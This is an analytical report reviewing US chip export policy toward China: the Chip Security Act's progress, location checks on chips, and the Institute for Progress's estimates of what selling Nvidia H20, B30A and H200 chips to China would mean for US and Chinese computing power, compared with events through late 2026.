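The announcement largely settles whether location checks are feasible, since Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It is much weaker evidence that the checks catch smugglers, because the covered chips belong mostly to customers who volunteered, and Megaspeed alone imported more chips (136,000) than the tool covers. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. It would apply to a company like Megaspeed, which rented out computing power, but not to a shell company that buys servers and resells them. In Grunewald and Fist's model, such resellers moved most of the smuggled chips.

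### The bill in Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act. In 2025 he drafted an amendment to add it to the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the attempt failed. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, as Huizenga's office announced in *UNANIMOUS*. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, said in its release, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), that a country exporting advanced chips needed confidence that they would not reach the Chinese military.

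Huizenga then prepared a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the next defence bill. It starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms, in which Commerce would have to consult the public and other departments. This partly answers the complaint that Cotton's version put the mandate before the study.

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that by July lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, a plan Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains. The full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared it with the Senate committee's version. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to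 China*, described Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, as the last lawmaker whose approval the three chip measures needed. Scott gave his approval on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to the committee.

The Chip Security Act was close to passage in early December 2026, but negotiators still had to release the final defence package and both chambers had to vote on it. The bill had also become more flexible. Faisal wrote that Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and the draft that Newsroom America described in November allowed facility inspections, company attestations or pings. Under that draft, Commerce could accept a company's signed statement about where its chips were, without requiring any chip to respond to a ping.

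## What did IFP say would follow from selling H20, B30A and H200 chips to China?

Smuggling matters less if Chinese companies can buy good chips legally. In 2025 IFP published papers against selling Nvidia's H20, B30A and H200 chips to China. By the end of the year the US government had restricted H20 sales and then allowed them again, refused to allow B30A sales, and approved H200 sales.

### The H20 and the supercomputer rule

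IFP wrote *The H20 Problem* in April 2025, after The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. At about $12,000 each, $16 billion would buy 1.33 million chips, and China already had roughly a million. IFP was concerned about inference, at which the H20 outperformed even the H100. IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's speed, so the H20 would be about twice as fast as the best Chinese alternative.

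IFP also wrote that the order was over six times the size of Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis that was then the world's largest. That is true of the number of chips, but Colossus used H100s. The three companies' 1.33 million H20s and Colossus's 200,000 H100s each had a total TPP of about 3.2 billion, so the order was about equal to one Colossus for training.

The H20 was below BIS's chip thresholds, but a separate rule forbids exporting such chips for use in a "supercomputer" in China. BIS defines this as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform at least 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion calculations per second) on 32-bit numbers. At IFP's figure of 74 teraflops (74 trillion calculations per second) per H20, about 2,700 chips would reach that speed, and IFP estimated that they would fit in 15,300 cubic feet. To comply, the buyers would have had to split their order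 among at least 494 separate clusters, which IFP thought very unlikely because chips are more useful in large clusters.

The figure of 74 teraflops is for TF32, a format that gains speed by keeping fewer digits than a standard 32-bit number. The H20 reaches 44 teraflops with standard 32-bit numbers (FP32), a figure IFP's appendix also lists. At that speed, the limit would be about 4,500 chips and the buyers would need 294 clusters, which is still implausible for three companies.

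The lower figure weakens IFP's evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule. IFP calculated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s, whereas DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in under two months. With 4,500 chips, Tencent would have needed about two to five months. Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, and in its published instructions it mentions H20s only for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model after its main training.

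Shortly after IFP published the paper, Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing that it now needed a licence to export H20s to China. IFP added an editor's note saying the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. The filing describes a licence requirement that "addresses the risk" of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, but does not mention a violation.

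IFP argued that stopping H20 orders would free manufacturing capacity for American customers. That may be true of future production, but Nvidia later expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, which suggests that it could not easily redirect what it had already made or ordered.

### Reversals in 2025

The government told Nvidia about the licence requirement on 9 April and said on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. It was unclear at the time whether the government would grant any licences, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In mid-July, Nvidia said that the government would grant them and that the company would resume sales. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

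China then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors, and by October regulators had banned the purchases, according to IFP.

President Trump had meanwhile suggested that he might allow sales of a chip from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. In early November he refused to let China have the B30A, which seemed to fit this description. On 8 December he approved the H200, the best Hopper chip. IFP had published its paper on the B30A nine days before the refusal and its paper on the H200 the day before the approval, so the timing is little evidence for or against IFP's influence.

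### How the B30A model works

Nvidia's flagship B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Press reports described the B30A as half a B300, with one die and four stacks, at about half the price. The Institute for Progress argued in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that halving the chip would achieve little, because a buyer could link twice as many chips.

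IFP estimated that a B30A cluster as powerful as a given B300 cluster would cost 1.1 times as much for servers, twice as much for networking and 0.8 times as much for energy. These items normally make up 71%, 19% and 10% of a cluster's cost. The B30A cluster would therefore cost 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24 times as much overall, which IFP rounded to a 20% premium.

It then estimated how much computing power each country would obtain in 2026, using the processing performance of one B300 as its unit. It expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000. Buyers in the United States would get 75% of the American chips that did not go to China. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 5.17 million B300-equivalents, 31 times as many as China.

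If smugglers take 4% of American output (the share IFP derived from the CNAS median for 2024) and chipmakers cannot make more to compensate, China gains 276,000 B300-equivalents, bringing its total to 443,000. American buyers get 75% of the remaining 6.61 million, or 4.96 million, and the ratio of American to Chinese chips falls to 11.2. American buyers lose only 4% of their chips, but China's total more than doubles because it started so small.

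IFP's other cases differ in how much China buys and whether chipmakers can expand supply to meet the extra demand:

| Case for 2026 | US advantage if supply can expand | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, 4% smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
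| All US chip companies sell to China on a similar scale | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The 26% was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% is based on the assumption that Chinese firms would stockpile AI chips as they stockpiled chipmaking machines in 2024. In the last case, China would obtain 3.27 million B300-equivalents and the United States 2.84 million. IFP called this case extreme, since companies such as Google and Amazon generally rent out their own chips instead of selling them.

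The 4% in the smuggling case is also a large quantity, about a million H100s in a single year. That is more than one and a half times Epoch AI's later estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025. IFP had assumed that smuggling would grow as fast as American chip production.

These ratios count only chips made in 2026, not all the chips installed in each country. IFP put the existing American lead in AI supercomputing capacity at about five to one. If China obtained slightly more new chips than the United States for one year, the United States would still be ahead in total, though by much less. Press coverage such as Reuters' *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* (2025) could easily obscure this distinction. It cited an analysis, evidently IFP's, in which America's computing edge could shrink "from 30 to 1 to nothing within a year".

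### The H200 and number formats

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* by Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) estimated that training on H200s would cost about 50% more than training on B300s. An eight-chip H200 server performs 16 petaflops in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. A B300 server performs 36, so a Chinese lab would need 2.25 H200 servers to match it. At the paper's rental prices, those would cost 23% more than the B300 server. The lab would also pay more than twice as much for networking and about one and a half times as much for energy, which brings the total premium to roughly 45%.

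Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper chips, can also calculate with four-bit numbers (FP4). Four-bit calculations are less precise than eight-bit ones (FP8), but a B300 does them three times as fast. A lab that could train entirely in FP4 would get 108 petaflops from a B300 server, and matching that with H200s would cost between four and five times as much. Khan and colleagues used FP8 for their main comparison because they knew of no company that had made full use of FP4 in training a large model. They expected some companies to try in 2026.

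FP4 makes less difference to inference, where memory speed is usually the limit. An H200 can store a model in four-bit numbers and convert them to eight bits for the calculations, which saves most of the same memory traffic. Nvidia advertised its GB200 Blackwell system as 30 times faster than the H200 at inference. Khan and colleagues reduced this to about 1.7 times per dollar after adjusting for FP4 (a factor of 2), better networking of the H200s (3.5) and the H200's lower price (2.5). The networking adjustment assumes a configuration that closely links up to 256 Hopper chips, which Nvidia no longer seems to sell. Without it, they estimated Blackwell's advantage at 2.5 to 5 times for large models that must respond quickly.

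The number format also changes the estimated American lead. With no exports or smuggling, the lead would be 21x if everyone used FP8 and 49x if American companies made full use of FP4. The paper is inconsistent about the lead under unlimited H200 sales. Its summary gives a range of 1.2x to 6.7x, while its main text gives two ranges, 1.3x to 4.0x and 2.1x to 6.7x, and attributes both to the use of FP4. The lower range must be for FP8, since FP4 increases the American lead. That still leaves the small difference between 1.2x and 1.3x unexplained.

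### The case for selling

Huawei's recent progress was a major reason the White House approved the H200, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Officials compared the H200 with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. They also wanted Chinese developers to keep using CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia chips. If those developers moved to Huawei, they would improve its software and give it the revenue to expand. Officials considered flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei.

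TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?* reported that Trump also said the sales would support American jobs and preserve US leverage. Huang made a broader commercial argument in April 2026, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The disagreement is largely about whether Huawei is short of customers or chips. If it lacks customers, each Nvidia sale takes business from it, but if it already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's chips just add to China's computing power.

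IFP believed Huawei was short of chips. It collected five estimates of the company's 2025 output, which ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 4% of American production. Memory was the tightest constraint, and IFP expected China to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only about 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained TSMC dies and Korean memory from stockpiles. IFP therefore wanted to hold Huawei back by restricting the machines and memory it needed, not by competing for its customers.

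IFP also argued that Beijing would make sure Huawei had customers whatever the United States did, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Khan and colleagues accepted in a footnote that a complete ban might push more expert software developers towards Huawei. But Chinese authorities had already made DeepSeek use Huawei's chips, even though it owned Nvidia ones, and a training run had failed as a result.

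Analysts outside IFP partly agreed. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave a much higher estimate for processor dies, calculating that Chinese factories could make tens of millions a year if they made nothing else. But according to IFP, SemiAnalysis expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut Huawei's output to 62,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025, assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 but estimated that their combined computing power would be only 4% of Nvidia's.

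### What happened in 2026

BIS issued its H200 rule in January 2026. Under the rule, BIS reviews each application separately and limits exports of a chip to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. Applicants must certify that their sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. IFP estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the rule would allow exports of up to a million chips. Adding a million H200s to China's side of the October model reduces the American advantage from 31 to about 12, a large reduction but far smaller than the one IFP had estimated for unlimited sales.

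IFP found little public evidence that selling H200s from stock would deprive American customers of chips, since Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and few buyers for them outside China. Making new H200s, however, would use memory that could go into B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, the United States would lose about 1.7 units of processing performance for each unit China gained. This estimate assumes that memory suppliers cannot expand production, and they had reported being sold out for 2026.

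IFP also estimated that the million chips would equal about four times what China could make itself that year. This implies a forecast of roughly 66,000 B300-equivalents for Chinese production, well under half the 167,000 forecast in IFP's October model. With the lower figure, the American advantage without exports would be nearly 80 to 1, and each imported chip would matter more to China.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, but Beijing was slow to approve the imports. Nvidia made about 250,000 more and then paused production in March while it waited for approval. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August but still forecast no data-centre revenue there.

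Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is at most about 89,000 H200s, which would lower the ratio in the October model only from 31 to about 27. The government routed the chips through the United States so that it could charge a 25% tariff, which would raise roughly $600 million on those sales.

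IFP was right that Chinese companies wanted the chips and that Beijing would protect Huawei's market. That protection also undermines the White House's case, because American chips cannot keep Chinese developers on CUDA if Beijing keeps the chips out. But IFP had expected Chinese import restrictions to be brief or limited, as long as Beijing cared about not falling further behind in AI. Instead, Beijing held back large-scale H200 imports even as Chinese companies' shortage of computing power worsened.

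On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne relayed a report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. Those chips amount to about 158,000 B300-equivalents, nearly as much as IFP's October estimate of China's total production for the year.
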